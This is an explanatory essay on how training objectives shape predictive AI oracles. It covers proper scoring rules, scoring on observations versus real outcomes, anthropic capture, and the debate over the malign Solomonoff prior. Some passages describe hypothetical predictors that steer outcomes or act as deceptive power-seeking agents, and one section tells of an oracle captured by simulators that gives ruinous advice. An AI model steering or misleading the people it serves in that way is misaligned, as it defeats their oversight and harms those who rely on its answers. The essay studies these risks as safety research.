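# How Training Objectives Shape the Incentives of AI Systems That Only Make Predictions

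## What a predictive oracle is, and the questions to ask about its training

A predictive oracle, or predictor, is an AI system whose only outputs are answers to questions or probabilities of events. Someone asks whether a drug will pass its trial, or how likely a bank is to fail within the year, and the system returns a sentence or a number. It does not send emails, move money or run machinery; the people who asked take any action themselves. AI safety researchers have discussed such systems for well over a decade because they seem to offer much of the benefit of a very capable AI at less risk. Whether they do depends largely on how developers train them, and in particular on which answers developers score as good during training.

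*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), an early scholarly treatment, defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the term. The case for building an oracle starts from a worry about agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. A capable agent whose goals are slightly wrong may resist correction, because staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. Removing the ability to act, leaving one channel for answers and having a human decide whether to act on them would prevent many of the ways such a system could cause harm.

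Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that even a perfectly boxed oracle affects the world through its answers, because people read them and act on them. In their simplest model, the oracle picks one output from a list. At least one of those outputs would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release carries the highest reward, so a system that maximises reward picks that output. The model is deliberately pessimistic, and much of the pessimism comes from assuming that the system inside the box is already an agent maximising reward.

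Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had attacked that assumption in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on AI risk. In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, his example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and has no reason to trick the driver. He called such software a tool. A tool and an agent both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would do best by some measure. The agent then takes that action, while the tool shows the calculation to a person. Karnofsky complained that writers on oracles kept picturing an agent trapped in a box, and he saw no reason to expect deception from a program that only calculates and displays.

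Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had debated the idea with Karnofsky in 2011, objected that the step labelled "prediction" hid too many details. To forecast what follows from a piece of advice, a system has to make some assumption about the advice, for instance that people will read and react to it, and Karnofsky's outline didn't specify which. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, listed ways a question-answerer could do better at its task by changing its surroundings. Its responses might lead users to ask easier questions, or make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

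Karnofsky seems right that a system can answer questions without having goals. But "tool" describes a system's output and leaves open how the system came to produce it. The programmers of a route planner wrote its scoring step by hand, so they can tell what it computes. Developers who train a neural network know what they trained it on, but they know less about what it computes. The most recent large proposal of this type, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), focuses on how the predictor is trained. It distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes, and it aims to produce the honest predictor through training. It describes earlier work as mostly trying to contain a superintelligence that already existed.

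### Loss, training and honest forecasts

A neural network turns a question into an answer using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the network on an example, compares its answer with a recorded correct answer, and computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this for many examples. The *training objective* is the quantity that training minimizes, or maximizes if the developers use rewards instead of losses. For a forecaster, it might be the average loss over all forecasts, often with an added term that favours simpler solutions.

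For probabilities the choice of loss needs some care. Suppose the forecast gives an event probability *p*, and write *o* = 1 if the event happens and *o* = 0 if it does not. Two losses are in wide use:

- The **Brier loss** is (*p* − *o*)², the squared distance between forecast and outcome.
- The **logarithmic loss** is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not.

Now let the true chance of rain tomorrow be 0.7, and suppose that the forecaster knows this. The expected Brier loss, averaged over the two possible outcomes, is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², and the expected logarithmic loss is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). For several possible reports they come to:

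| Reported probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.639 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite |

Both columns reach their minimum at 0.7, the true probability. The derivative of the expected Brier loss is 2*p* − 1.4, which is zero only at *p* = 0.7, and the derivative of the expected logarithmic loss is zero at the same point. A rule whose expected loss is lowest at the true probability is a *proper scoring rule*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition in terms of scores, where higher is better. S(*p*, *q*) is the expected score of reporting *p* when outcomes follow the distribution *q*. The rule is proper if S(*q*, *q*) ≥ S(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and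 *q*, and strictly proper if every report other than *q* does strictly worse.

Many natural-looking rules fail the test. If the loss were the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, the expected loss in the rain example would be 0.7 − 0.4*p*. This is lowest when *p* is 1.0, so a forecaster trained this way would learn to report certainty about any event that is more likely than not.

Developers also use a proper scoring rule in the first stage of training language models. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the cross-entropy loss on the next piece of text is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Much of modern AI therefore begins as a forecaster of text.

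The calculation assumed that the chance of rain was 0.7 whatever the forecaster said. The expected Brier loss for a forecast of *p* is then 0.7 × 0.3 + (*p* − 0.7)². An honest forecast makes the second term zero and leaves a loss of 0.21, which comes from the unpredictability of the weather. A rain forecast cannot reduce this remaining loss, but a forecast that changes people's behaviour might, and the guarantee that honesty minimises expected loss does not extend to such cases.

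### What the objective rewards and what the system pursues

People who say that an oracle "has an incentive" to mislead may mean that misleading answers would get a lower loss, which one can work out from the objective before training. They may also mean that the trained system chooses its answers because of their consequences. That depends on the mechanism that training produced, which the loss formula does not specify.

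We cannot infer what mechanism a system has learned from its training objective alone. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the term Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the belief that training yields a model that actually satisfies its objective. They give three reasons why this assumption fails in practice. The network may be unable to represent the best possible function, the optimisation stops short of the best parameters, and the training data are a finite and often skewed sample of the situations the system will meet. The shortage of data matters most for oracles, because it leaves open what the system has learned. In one of their examples, an image classifier trained to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature learned to associate leafy backgrounds with insects, and it failed when insects appeared elsewhere.

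Two systems with the same loss on every training example may work quite differently inside. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists things that a language model trained on prediction could turn out to be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent minimising its own loss, an agent maximising its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. All of these might give the same answers on stored training text, but their answers would differ later. For example, if a slightly worse answer today would make tomorrow's questions easier, the agent maximising long-run accuracy would have a reason to give the worse answer, and the plain predictive model would not.

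The standard vocabulary for this comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and Evan Hubinger, a co-author, explained it in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. *Outer alignment* is the problem of matching the loss function to what people want. *Inner alignment* is the problem of matching the objective a model learns to follow to that loss function. For an oracle, the outer question is whether a system that scored perfectly would be worth having, and the inner question is whether training produced that system or another one that only scored well on the examples. Maier and colleagues use "inner misalignment" slightly more broadly, for any gap between the trained model and the optimal one, including ordinary errors in a system that follows no objective.

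Under a stricter version of the outer question, which Hubinger calls outer alignment "at optimum", every possible model that performs optimally on the loss must be aligned with our goals. Lukas Finnveden argues in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that many prediction tasks meet this standard. A model that answers every question in science and mathematics correctly cannot work against its users, because any change to an answer would make it wrong. He makes an exception for models asked about a future that their own predictions can affect. His argument still leaves much to the inner question, because nobody can check that a model is optimal on questions it has not yet been given.

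There is still disagreement about how hard inner alignment is for predictors. Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is the easiest case they know of, because the objective is so simple. They also hold that someone who knows only that a model was trained to predict cannot safely do anything with it. These positions are compatible, because a simple objective may be easier to instill in a model, but one would still need evidence that training had done so.

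The objective still matters, because training pushes towards whatever lowers the loss. If steering the world is rewarded, a system may learn to do it. An objective that never rewards steering removes a major cause of it. Analysis of the objective shows what training encourages, but finding out what the system learned also requires evidence about the training process and the trained system.

### The camera and the scene

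A loss compares the forecast with a target, and the choice of target determines what an honest answer is about. *Scoring on own observations* counts a prediction as right if it matches the input the system later receives. *Scoring on real-world outcomes* counts it as right if it matches what happens in the actual world of the people who asked.

Hubinger and colleagues take the standard example from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others on how to extract a model's knowledge. A security camera films a diamond in a vault, and the owner trains a system to predict the camera's future pictures. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens that shows the diamond still in place. A system that predicts only the pictures would make the same prediction for that theft as for a night without a theft.

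Suppose the evidence supports a 75% chance that the diamond stays, a 20% chance of a theft hidden by a screen, and a 5% chance of a theft in plain view. The camera will then show a diamond with probability 0.95, but the diamond will be there with probability only 0.75. If the Brier loss compares forecasts with the camera feed, the expected loss is 0.0475 for reporting 0.95 and 0.0875 for reporting 0.75, so training pushes towards 0.95. This is an honest, well-calibrated forecast of the feed, but an owner who reads it as a forecast of the diamond will think the risk of theft is 5% when it is 25%. The Brier score is proper whether forecasts are compared with the feed or with the diamond, so using a proper score doesn't ensure that the system forecasts what the owner wants to know.

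Most training data will not show which of the two a system has learned to predict. If nobody tampered with the camera while the owner was collecting examples, the feed always matched the vault, so a predictor of feeds had the same loss as a predictor of diamonds. The owner could have a guard inspect the vault and type in the result. This would defeat the screen, but somebody could falsify the typed entry too. A training program always computes the loss from some record. To score predictions on real-world outcomes, designers have to specify that the record stands for a state of the world, and then find a way to get the trained system to treat it that way.

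Language models have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Hubinger and colleagues describe a language model's "camera" as the whole process that collects text from the internet, filters it and turns it into training data. Such a model directly predicts what people will have written about a claim, which can differ from whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues try to separate the two in the data by recording most sources in the form "this author asserted X" and treating "X is true" as a separate statement whose probability the predictor must infer.

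In the camera example, the feed and the vault are both in the owner's world. Scoring a system on its own observations doesn't guarantee even that, because its predictions are compared with whatever input it later receives, wherever it is running. A sufficiently capable predictor might give some weight to the possibility that it is running inside a simulation.

### The checks, in order

A particular oracle can be judged by asking five questions, in an order that saves work. For instance, if no answer can affect what the oracle is scored against, it matters much less which answers get scored. The vault predictor can serve as the example throughout.

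1. **What does the score refer to?** It may be the camera feed, the guard's typed entry or the diamond itself. This fixes what a perfectly honest answer would be an answer to.

2. **Can the answers move it?** A forecast about last month's footage changes nothing. A forecast of a theft tonight may lead the owner to hire guards, and then the forecast has altered the chance of the event it describes.

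3. **Which answers get scored?** The owner might score every forecast, or only those that stayed sealed until the night was over. Armstrong and O'Rourke built one of their two designs on this choice, because a forecast that nobody has read cannot have influenced anyone.

4. **What does training select?** The loss formula is one part of this. Developers also choose among saved versions of a model and retrain on new data, and if they keep whichever version did best in live use, they select for whatever made it do well, including any influence it had on events. It matters too whether training rewards accuracy on the present question alone, a property called *myopia*, or accuracy over a long run of questions.

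5. **How do people use the answers?** An owner who reads the forecast alongside the guard's report runs a modest risk. An owner who lets a program adopt whichever security plan has the best forecast runs a larger one, because that program will search through the plans for a good picture on the camera, and some of the plans that produce a good picture may do so by way of a screen.

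## When the score refers to what the system itself will observe

A very capable oracle scored on its own observations might reason that its next input could come from a simulation rather than from the world of the people who asked. David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes an oracle that gives ruinous advice for this reason, even though it reports exactly what it expects to see.

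In his story, humanity must either fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its territorial demands. People ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the decision ten years later, first supposing that they fight and then supposing that they give in. By ordinary reckoning humanity would win, and the demands are costly and unjust, so fighting should get the higher probability. The oracle reasons differently:

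1. Simulating an oracle at the moment of a great decision is cheap, because the simulator only has to produce the oracle and its inputs. For every real occasion of this kind there may be millions of simulated ones, so the oracle is probably in a simulation.
2. Somebody had a reason to run it. A likely reason is to influence real oracles that go through this same reasoning, and through them the civilisations that take their advice.
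3. The oracle can estimate what such simulators want by working out which civilisations tend to arise and run these simulations. It finds that human values are unusual and that the aliens' values are more common, so the simulators probably favour the aliens.
4. Simulators with that aim would show a disapproving president to an oracle that recommended war, and an approving one to an oracle that recommended giving in.
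5. The oracle therefore expects to observe approval if the humans give in, and it reports a high probability of approval for that option.

The oracle is not lying here, and it has no sympathy for the aliens. They influence the real world only indirectly, because a real oracle has the same inputs as a simulated one and so cannot rule out being in one of their simulations. This is usually called *anthropic capture*, after anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one is a particular observer in a particular place.

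### One real site and nine simulated ones

A small invented case shows what happens to the forecast. Suppose the same inputs occur at ten sites, one real and nine simulated, and the oracle gives all ten equal weight. At the real site a plan has a 0.9 chance of a good outcome. At the simulated sites the operators always show a bad one, so the chance is 0. The oracle's probability of observing a good outcome is then

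0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09.

The people at the real site need to hear 0.9. The Brier loss favours a different report depending on where one measures it:

| Report | Expected loss averaged over the ten sites | Expected loss at the real site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.082 | 0.746 |
| 0.90 | 0.738 | 0.090 |

The Brier score still rewards the oracle for reporting its true probabilities, but the event being scored is the oracle's own observation, and the oracle does not know whether it will make that observation in the real world or in a simulation. The developers' records might not reveal the problem. Simulators have no motive to interfere on everyday questions, so simulated inputs would match real ones, and the oracle could build up an excellent record before the one question the simulators cared about.

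If giving in, the other option in the story, has a 0.3 chance of approval at the real site and a chance of 1 in the simulations, the oracle reports 0.09 for war and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.93 for giving in, which reverses the true ranking. This can happen even when the simulations hold less than half of the total weight. If their share is *s*, the oracle reports 0.9(1 − *s*) for war and 0.3(1 − *s*) + *s* for giving in, so the ranking reverses once *s* exceeds 0.375.

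Matolcsi identifies two mistakes in how the humans used their oracle. One is that they and the oracle had different evidence about simulations. A poor farmer on the border has good reason to doubt that anyone would simulate his life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle lacks this reason because its only evidence of the farmer is a few words of input, which a simulator could easily supply.

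He thinks the more serious mistake is that people asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. A real decision may determine what happens to a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a low-compute simulation affects very little. If the real site in the example matters a thousand times as much as each simulated one, weighting the sites accordingly gives 0.89 for war and 0.31 for giving in, close to the true figures. A score based on the oracle's own observations does not include these weights. Another remedy would be to redefine the score so that simulated outcomes do not count.

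### Solomonoff induction and its prior

Matolcsi wrote the story as a simpler version of an older argument about *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method treats all data as a string of bits and uses computer programs as hypotheses. It starts by giving each program of *L* bits a weight proportional to 2^−*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match and predicts the next bit by combining the predictions of the rest according to their weights. Suppose that after 0101 only two programs remain, a 10-bit program that continues with 0 and a 12-bit program that continues with 1. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives 0 a probability of 0.8.

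The full version also allows hypotheses that give probabilities instead of definite bits. Its forecast comes from a weighted sum, ξ(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ μᵢ(*x*), where μᵢ(*x*) is the probability hypothesis *i* gives the string *x*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard weights, *w*ᵢ = 2^−*K*(*i*), where *K*(*i*) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number *i*. The resulting starting distribution is called the *universal prior*.

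*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives the guarantee that makes the mixture appealing. The sum ξ(*x*) is at least as large as any single term *w*ᵢ μᵢ(*x*). Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by at most −log *w*ᵢ, however long the string gets. If the best available hypothesis has a weight of 2^−500, the mixture's total loss will be at most 500 bits higher than that hypothesis's. The mixture can therefore learn any pattern that a computer could generate.

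No computer can run the method exactly. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of a proof of this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a computer can generate a string in which every bit is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this string, so a method that learns every computable pattern cannot itself be computable.

The prior also depends on the programming language used to measure length. The usual replies to these two problems are that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate and that computable approximations exist. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these replies are in tension because the approximations do not always converge.

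### Why the universal prior might be malign

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that a preference for short programs is not neutral, because some short programs simulate whole universes whose inhabitants may try to shape what the programs print. A prior that gives weight to such programs is called *malign*.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restated the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning, with an added instruction that picks out the typing. A fourth could simulate a different universe where somebody is simulating ours. A program's weight under this prior depends only on its length, not its running time, so the fourth program isn't penalized for being roundabout. Xu compares it to working in a clumsy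 programming language, where the shortest way to write almost anything is to call up a better language and write it there.

If the other universe has simple laws, its inhabitants could discover them and realise that their own behaviour contributes to the universal prior. They could look for places in their universe that a short program would probably read as output. They could then write accurate predictions of our data there, and a false one when an important decision depended on it.

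Xu argues that a program which predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one which just predicts well, because nobody has to write the cheating into it. The program specifies only a universe and a place to read from, and the universe's inhabitants come up with the strategy.

The guarantee about total loss doesn't exclude this either, because it limits the sum of the errors but not which forecasts contain them. Reporting 0.09 instead of 0.9 for an event that then happens adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to the loss. That is less than 1% of a 500-bit allowance, yet that forecast could be the only one anybody used for a decision.

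### Comparing the weights in bits

Whether the malign programs dominate depends on their lengths. The program that we would like the predictor to rely on has to specify our universe and then the position of our sensor within it. The rival has to specify the simulators' universe and the place where the program reads its output. It also pays for the fact that the simulators spread their efforts over many predictions, of which ours is one. If the first program has length *L* and the rival has length *L*′, the rival has 2^(*L* − *L*′) times the weight. Here is a tally with made-up numbers:

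| What the program has to specify | Intended program | Rival program |
|---|---|---|
| A universe | 300 bits | 320 bits |
| The sensor, or the place to read output | 200 bits | 50 bits |
| Our prediction among those the simulators target | none | 127 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 497 bits |

The rival is three bits shorter, so it has eight times the weight and accounts for 89% of the forecast. If it were ten bits longer than it is, its share would fall to 0.8%. The conclusion is therefore very sensitive to quantities that nobody knows how to measure, and a 2% error in estimating the rival's length would reverse it.

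Xu gives rough estimates of how much information it takes to specify a universe with reasoning inhabitants. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule and can produce very complicated behaviour. He puts the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading output at about 16 bytes in total, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for inhabited universes in general. He estimates that a predictor would have taken in a million bytes or more before an important decision. This makes a good case that inhabited universes have short descriptions. It does not settle the comparison, because the rival program must still account for the rest of the data at least as briefly as the intended program does, and a difference of ten bits is decisive.

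Xu also says the simulators can save 20 to 30 bits by targeting only users whose version of the prior happens to favour the simulators' own universe, perhaps one user in a million to one in a billion. They can save another 10 bits by targeting only important decisions, perhaps one decision in a thousand. These figures would give the simulators an advantage, but Xu presents them as guesses.

The number of simulations matters less here than in the ten-site example. Picking out one simulation among a trillion adds about 40 bits to a program, which divides its weight by about a trillion, so all trillion programs together weigh about as much as one program without those bits. Under the universal prior, simulators gain by being easy to locate with a short program. Matolcsi notes this difference and thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same.

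### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who researches Solomonoff induction, used to reject the argument. He thought that if ideal reasoning gave weight to the simulators, people should too, so the simulators' influence would not be an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, partly changed his mind.

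He was persuaded because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer. Under the universal prior, a string of data might record the inside of a star or a drifting cloud of dust. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is inside it, somewhere that supports thinking, but the universal prior needs extra bits to specify this. Hypotheses in which simulators produce the data avoid most of those bits, because simulators would only bother to simulate decision makers. Solomonoff induction may therefore give the simulation hypothesis more weight than people with the same data should. Wyeth finds it unclear whether this saving offsets the bits needed to specify the simulators' universe.

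He still has many reservations. For the attack to work, he lists these requirements on the simulators' universe:

- Its description must be short.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If a program had to describe intelligence directly, it would be shorter to use that description to locate the predictor in our own universe.
- Life probably has to evolve quickly, since pointing to a very late time may take many bits.
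- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes with which they have no contact, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need a great deal of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with other would-be manipulators, although they would find it hard to reason about one another.

The predictor's universe has to be computable and preferably simple, and the predictor must be able to reason about the simulators. Xu addresses the timing requirement by pointing out that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions and that the intended program must also specify a starting time. The other requirements remain. If only one in a thousand otherwise suitable universes met one of them, that requirement would add 10 bits to the rival, enough in the tally above to take it from near-total control to almost none.

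Wyeth adds that the simulators lose credibility over time, because hypotheses that predicted an intervention lose weight whenever a momentous decision passes and nothing strange follows. Wei Dai, whose defence of the argument Wyeth quotes, replies that simulators could keep starting fresh runs from the latest point at which nothing had happened. Wyeth thinks the predictor would eventually learn anyway, since only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, but that this could take many years. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

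### Can the simulators predict their victims?

A further objection starts from Putnam's result. The inhabitants of a program can do only what a program can do, so they cannot compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) argues that the inhabitants influence the universal prior but cannot work out what their influence will achieve. They could instead reason about the practical methods that real civilisations would use, but those methods would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe before printing anything is very slow.

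One commenter replied that manipulation does not require a full copy of the target. An expert on a panel of ten advisers can guess how a government decides whom to trust and exploit that process without replicating the government. This reasonably answers the claim that the simulators could achieve nothing, but it doesn't explain why a method built for practical use would give much weight to a slow, universe-sized program.

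Vanessa Kosoy's review of Xu's post argues instead that the danger does not depend on Solomonoff induction. She thinks it applies to any sufficiently powerful system that prefers simple explanations, can reason about which universes produce simulators, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own inputs. She calls the last property *Cartesian*, and scoring a system on its own observations encourages something close to it. Matolcsi's argument does not need Solomonoff induction either, since his simulators can live in a universe much like ours and his oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about them.

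This avoids the computability problem but brings back one that the universal prior had solved. An infinite universe contains infinitely many real sites and infinitely many simulated ones, so "most of them are simulated" has no meaning until somebody chooses a way to weight them. Matolcsi weights them by program length for lack of a better option, though he finds it bizarre to treat a moment as more real because it is easier to describe.

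### Do the simulators' aims cancel out?

An oracle that is sure it is in a simulation still needs to know what the simulators want. Several commenters on Matolcsi's post argued that it couldn't find out. They said that any observation is compatible with living in a simulation, and that simulators with almost any values would have reason to run one, so for every simulator that punishes war there would be another that punishes surrender.

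In the ten-site example, cancellation would correctly put war first again but leave the probabilities useless. If half the weight of the nine simulated sites rewards giving in and half rewards war, the oracle reports 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.45 = 0.54 for war and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.48 for giving in. The true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the gap has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.06. The ranking is also fragile, because it flips if just over 53% of the simulated weight favours giving in.

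This supports Matolcsi's reply. He expects that a superintelligent AI with a lot of computing power, perhaps running its own simulations, could learn something about how simulators' values are distributed, and his argument requires only a slight imbalance in that distribution. He also thinks all simulators, whatever their other values, would want us to hand power to an AI that works out what the possible simulators want and serves them. Xu makes a related point about the universal prior, which gives much less weight to longer programs. One simple universe might therefore outweigh all the others, in which case they could not cancel its influence.

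The critics are more convincing about how little anyone could learn about the simulators' aims, since the reasoning draws conclusions about the politics of unknown civilisations without any data. But their argument needs those aims to cancel out almost exactly, and not knowing the aims is no reason to think they do. An oracle that considered itself very unlikely to be in a simulation would be safer than one that relied on the aims cancelling out.

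Matolcsi does not think the matter is very relevant in the near term. He agreed with a commenter that training will not produce oracles like the one in his story, which is an ideal reasoner and not a network shaped by gradual adjustments. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, go further and reject Christiano's argument as a reason to expect extinction from systems trained to imitate humans. For present systems, the story is mainly useful for showing that an honest, capable and properly scored predictor can still mislead the people who rely on it.

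### Tampered and broken sensors

Matolcsi also remarks on more ordinary dangers in acting on predictions of what one will observe. The simplest is that sensors can be wrong, which can mislead people even if nobody intends to deceive them and the predictor has no strange beliefs. Suppose a river gauge jams whenever the water rises above four metres. A predictor scored on the gauge's readings should forecast four metres for every larger flood, and a town that took this for the height of the water would build its wall too low.

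The same problem arises in the vault example, with a thief instead of a jammed gauge. The camera had a 0.95 chance of showing the diamond, but the diamond had only a 0.75 chance of being there. The predictor may represent the theft accurately. Hubinger and colleagues picture the predictor as having a network of hidden states that stand for parts of the world, which it uses to work out what the camera will record. Forecasting the camera image well requires some model of the thief and the screen, but the forecast contains only the image.

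Asking conditional questions does not solve this problem. The owner may want to know what will happen if the diamond is still there in the morning, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can ask such a predictor to suppose only observations, not facts. The owner can ask it to suppose that the morning picture shows a diamond, but on the numbers above, the probability that the diamond is then really there is 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.79. The same problem arises when someone tells a language model to suppose that a text appeared on a newspaper's website, because somebody could have faked the address.

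Adding sensors helps to the extent that they are hard to fool at the same time. Suppose the owner adds a pressure plate under the diamond, and a thief who brings a screen also defeats the plate one time in four. Both sensors then report a diamond with probability 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80, and the diamond is there in 94% of those cases. In Matolcsi's story, even a guard who inspected the vault would not help, because the oracle would receive the guard's report as another input that the simulators could fake.

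## Scoring against the actual world instead

The oracle in Matolcsi's story gave ruinous advice because it tried to be right wherever it might be running. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested building the oracle to give its makers accurate answers in the world where they are, without giving any weight to its accuracy in simulations. Another commenter called the oracle defective because its users thought it predicted the real world, when it did well in simulations and terribly outside them.

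The ten-site example shows what the repair changes. Let *w*ᵢ be the probability the oracle gives to being at site *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the chance of a good outcome there, and let *c*ᵢ be how much a forecast made at that site counts towards the score. If the oracle reports *p*, its expected Brier loss is

Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ[(*p* − *q*ᵢ)² + *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)],

which is lowest when

*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*q*ᵢ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ.

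Scoring the predictor on its own observations sets every *c*ᵢ to 1, and the best report for war is 0.09. Scoring it on real-world outcomes sets *c* to 1 at the real site and 0 at the nine simulated ones. This leaves only one term, so the best report for war is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.3 for giving in, so war again ranks first.

The oracle can still assign a 90% probability to being in a simulation. That probability no longer affects its answer, because it now estimates how likely a good outcome is if this is the real site.

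"The world of the people who asked" is ambiguous, though, because some simulated sites may hold only the oracle and its inputs, while others hold a whole simulated Earth with people who want to know the answer. If three of the nine simulated sites have such people, and the score counts every site where somebody is asking, the oracle averages over four sites and reports 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225. Matolcsi anticipated this problem. Simulating humanity on one planet takes few resources compared with the value of influence over a universe, so an oracle that takes its users' existence for granted could still conclude that they are all in a simulation together. To get back to 0.9, designers must either leave simulated people out of the score or ask the oracle to be right about each world separately, without averaging.

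### Treating the simulation question as settled

Finnveden judges each world separately in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a reply to Hubinger. Hubinger had argued that some proposals for safe AI fail because they rely on prediction. He reasoned that optimal prediction means Bayesian inference from the universal prior, and that this prior is probably malign.

Finnveden thinks this argument proves too much. A system that imitates a person is predicting what that person will do, so the argument would make imitation misaligned too, yet Hubinger had counted a proposal based on imitation as probably fine. Finnveden also denies that inference from a universal prior is optimal. Universal priors based on different programming languages give different forecasts, so some must do better than others. If "optimal" means the lowest possible loss on every question the model is actually asked,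 then the best prior is one that simulators have not manipulated, because manipulation makes forecasts less accurate.

The optimal prediction depends on which cases the definition averages over. If they include every place where the same inputs occur, 0.09 is optimal and the simulators get the prediction they wanted. Finnveden instead treats whether the model is in a simulation as a fixed fact about its surroundings, which an optimal model would know. In the example with three simulated Earths, an optimal model would report 0.9 at the real site and 0 on each simulated Earth, so everyone who asked would get a correct answer. He adds that if our own world is a simulation, he would still want accurate predictions of it, since the simulators control everything here anyway.

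Finnveden tries to spell out the definition for language models. He starts from some past moment and considers all the histories that quantum randomness could have produced from it. He keeps those in which a model with the design and training data of GPT-3, an early large language model, existed in 2020. Optimal performance is then the best forecast of the text that researchers in those histories had not used for training. He specifies the date to exclude later civilisations that simulate their ancestors. He admits that the definition is contrived.

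A commenter objected that no system can tell whether it is in a simulation, so it can meet the standard only by always assuming that it isn't. An AI that assumes this seemed defective to the commenter, who argued that, as a general rule, one shouldn't build an AI to assume things one thinks might be false. The commenter also suspected that Finnveden was changing the definition of optimal performance only because the old one was too hard to meet.

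Finnveden agreed that he was mostly clarifying terms, but thought the existing definition already required good performance on what the model actually encounters. He also argued that a competent enough model could meet this standard. With unlimited data of the kind it will face in use, a model still couldn't distinguish the real world from a perfect copy, but it could detect whether anybody interferes, and only interfering simulators matter here. The standard also allows a model to consider simulations. Finnveden assigns some probability to being in one, so a perfect imitator of him would too.

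The commenter seems right that a definition doesn't protect anyone, since real developers have limited data. But Finnveden's version makes the malign prior a possible failure in learning the objective rather than a flaw in the objective itself.

Another commenter objected that "prediction" is not a definite target, because minimising expected loss requires a prior. Two people can both minimise expected Brier loss on the war question and still report different probabilities. If one person's prior gives simulations 90% of the weight, they will report 0.09, and if the other's gives them 1%, they will report 0.891. Defining the target as the loss on the questions that will actually come up avoids the choice of prior, but nobody can compute that loss during training, before the questions have come up. Developers therefore have to train on a substitute, and a malign hypothesis does its damage where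 the substitute differs from the target. The commenter concluded that, on this reading, calling prediction outer aligned is technically true but not very reassuring, because predicting well is the whole of the inner alignment problem.

### Weighting by stakes

Matolcsi's own remedy, weighting each site by how much depends on the decision there, gave 900 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.89, for a stake of 1,000 at the real site and 1 at each simulated one. As the stake at the real site grows, the answer approaches 0.9, so scoring on the actual world alone is the limiting case. But the number of simulations matters as much as the stake. With a real stake of *R* and *N* simulated sites with a stake of 1 each, the answer is 0.9*R* ÷ (*R* + *N*):

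| Simulated sites | *R* = 10 | *R* = 1,000 | *R* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.45 |

War ranks above giving in only if 0.9*R* > 0.3*R* + *N*, so *R* must be more than about 1.7 times *N*. The story has millions of simulations, so a thousandfold stake would be far too small.

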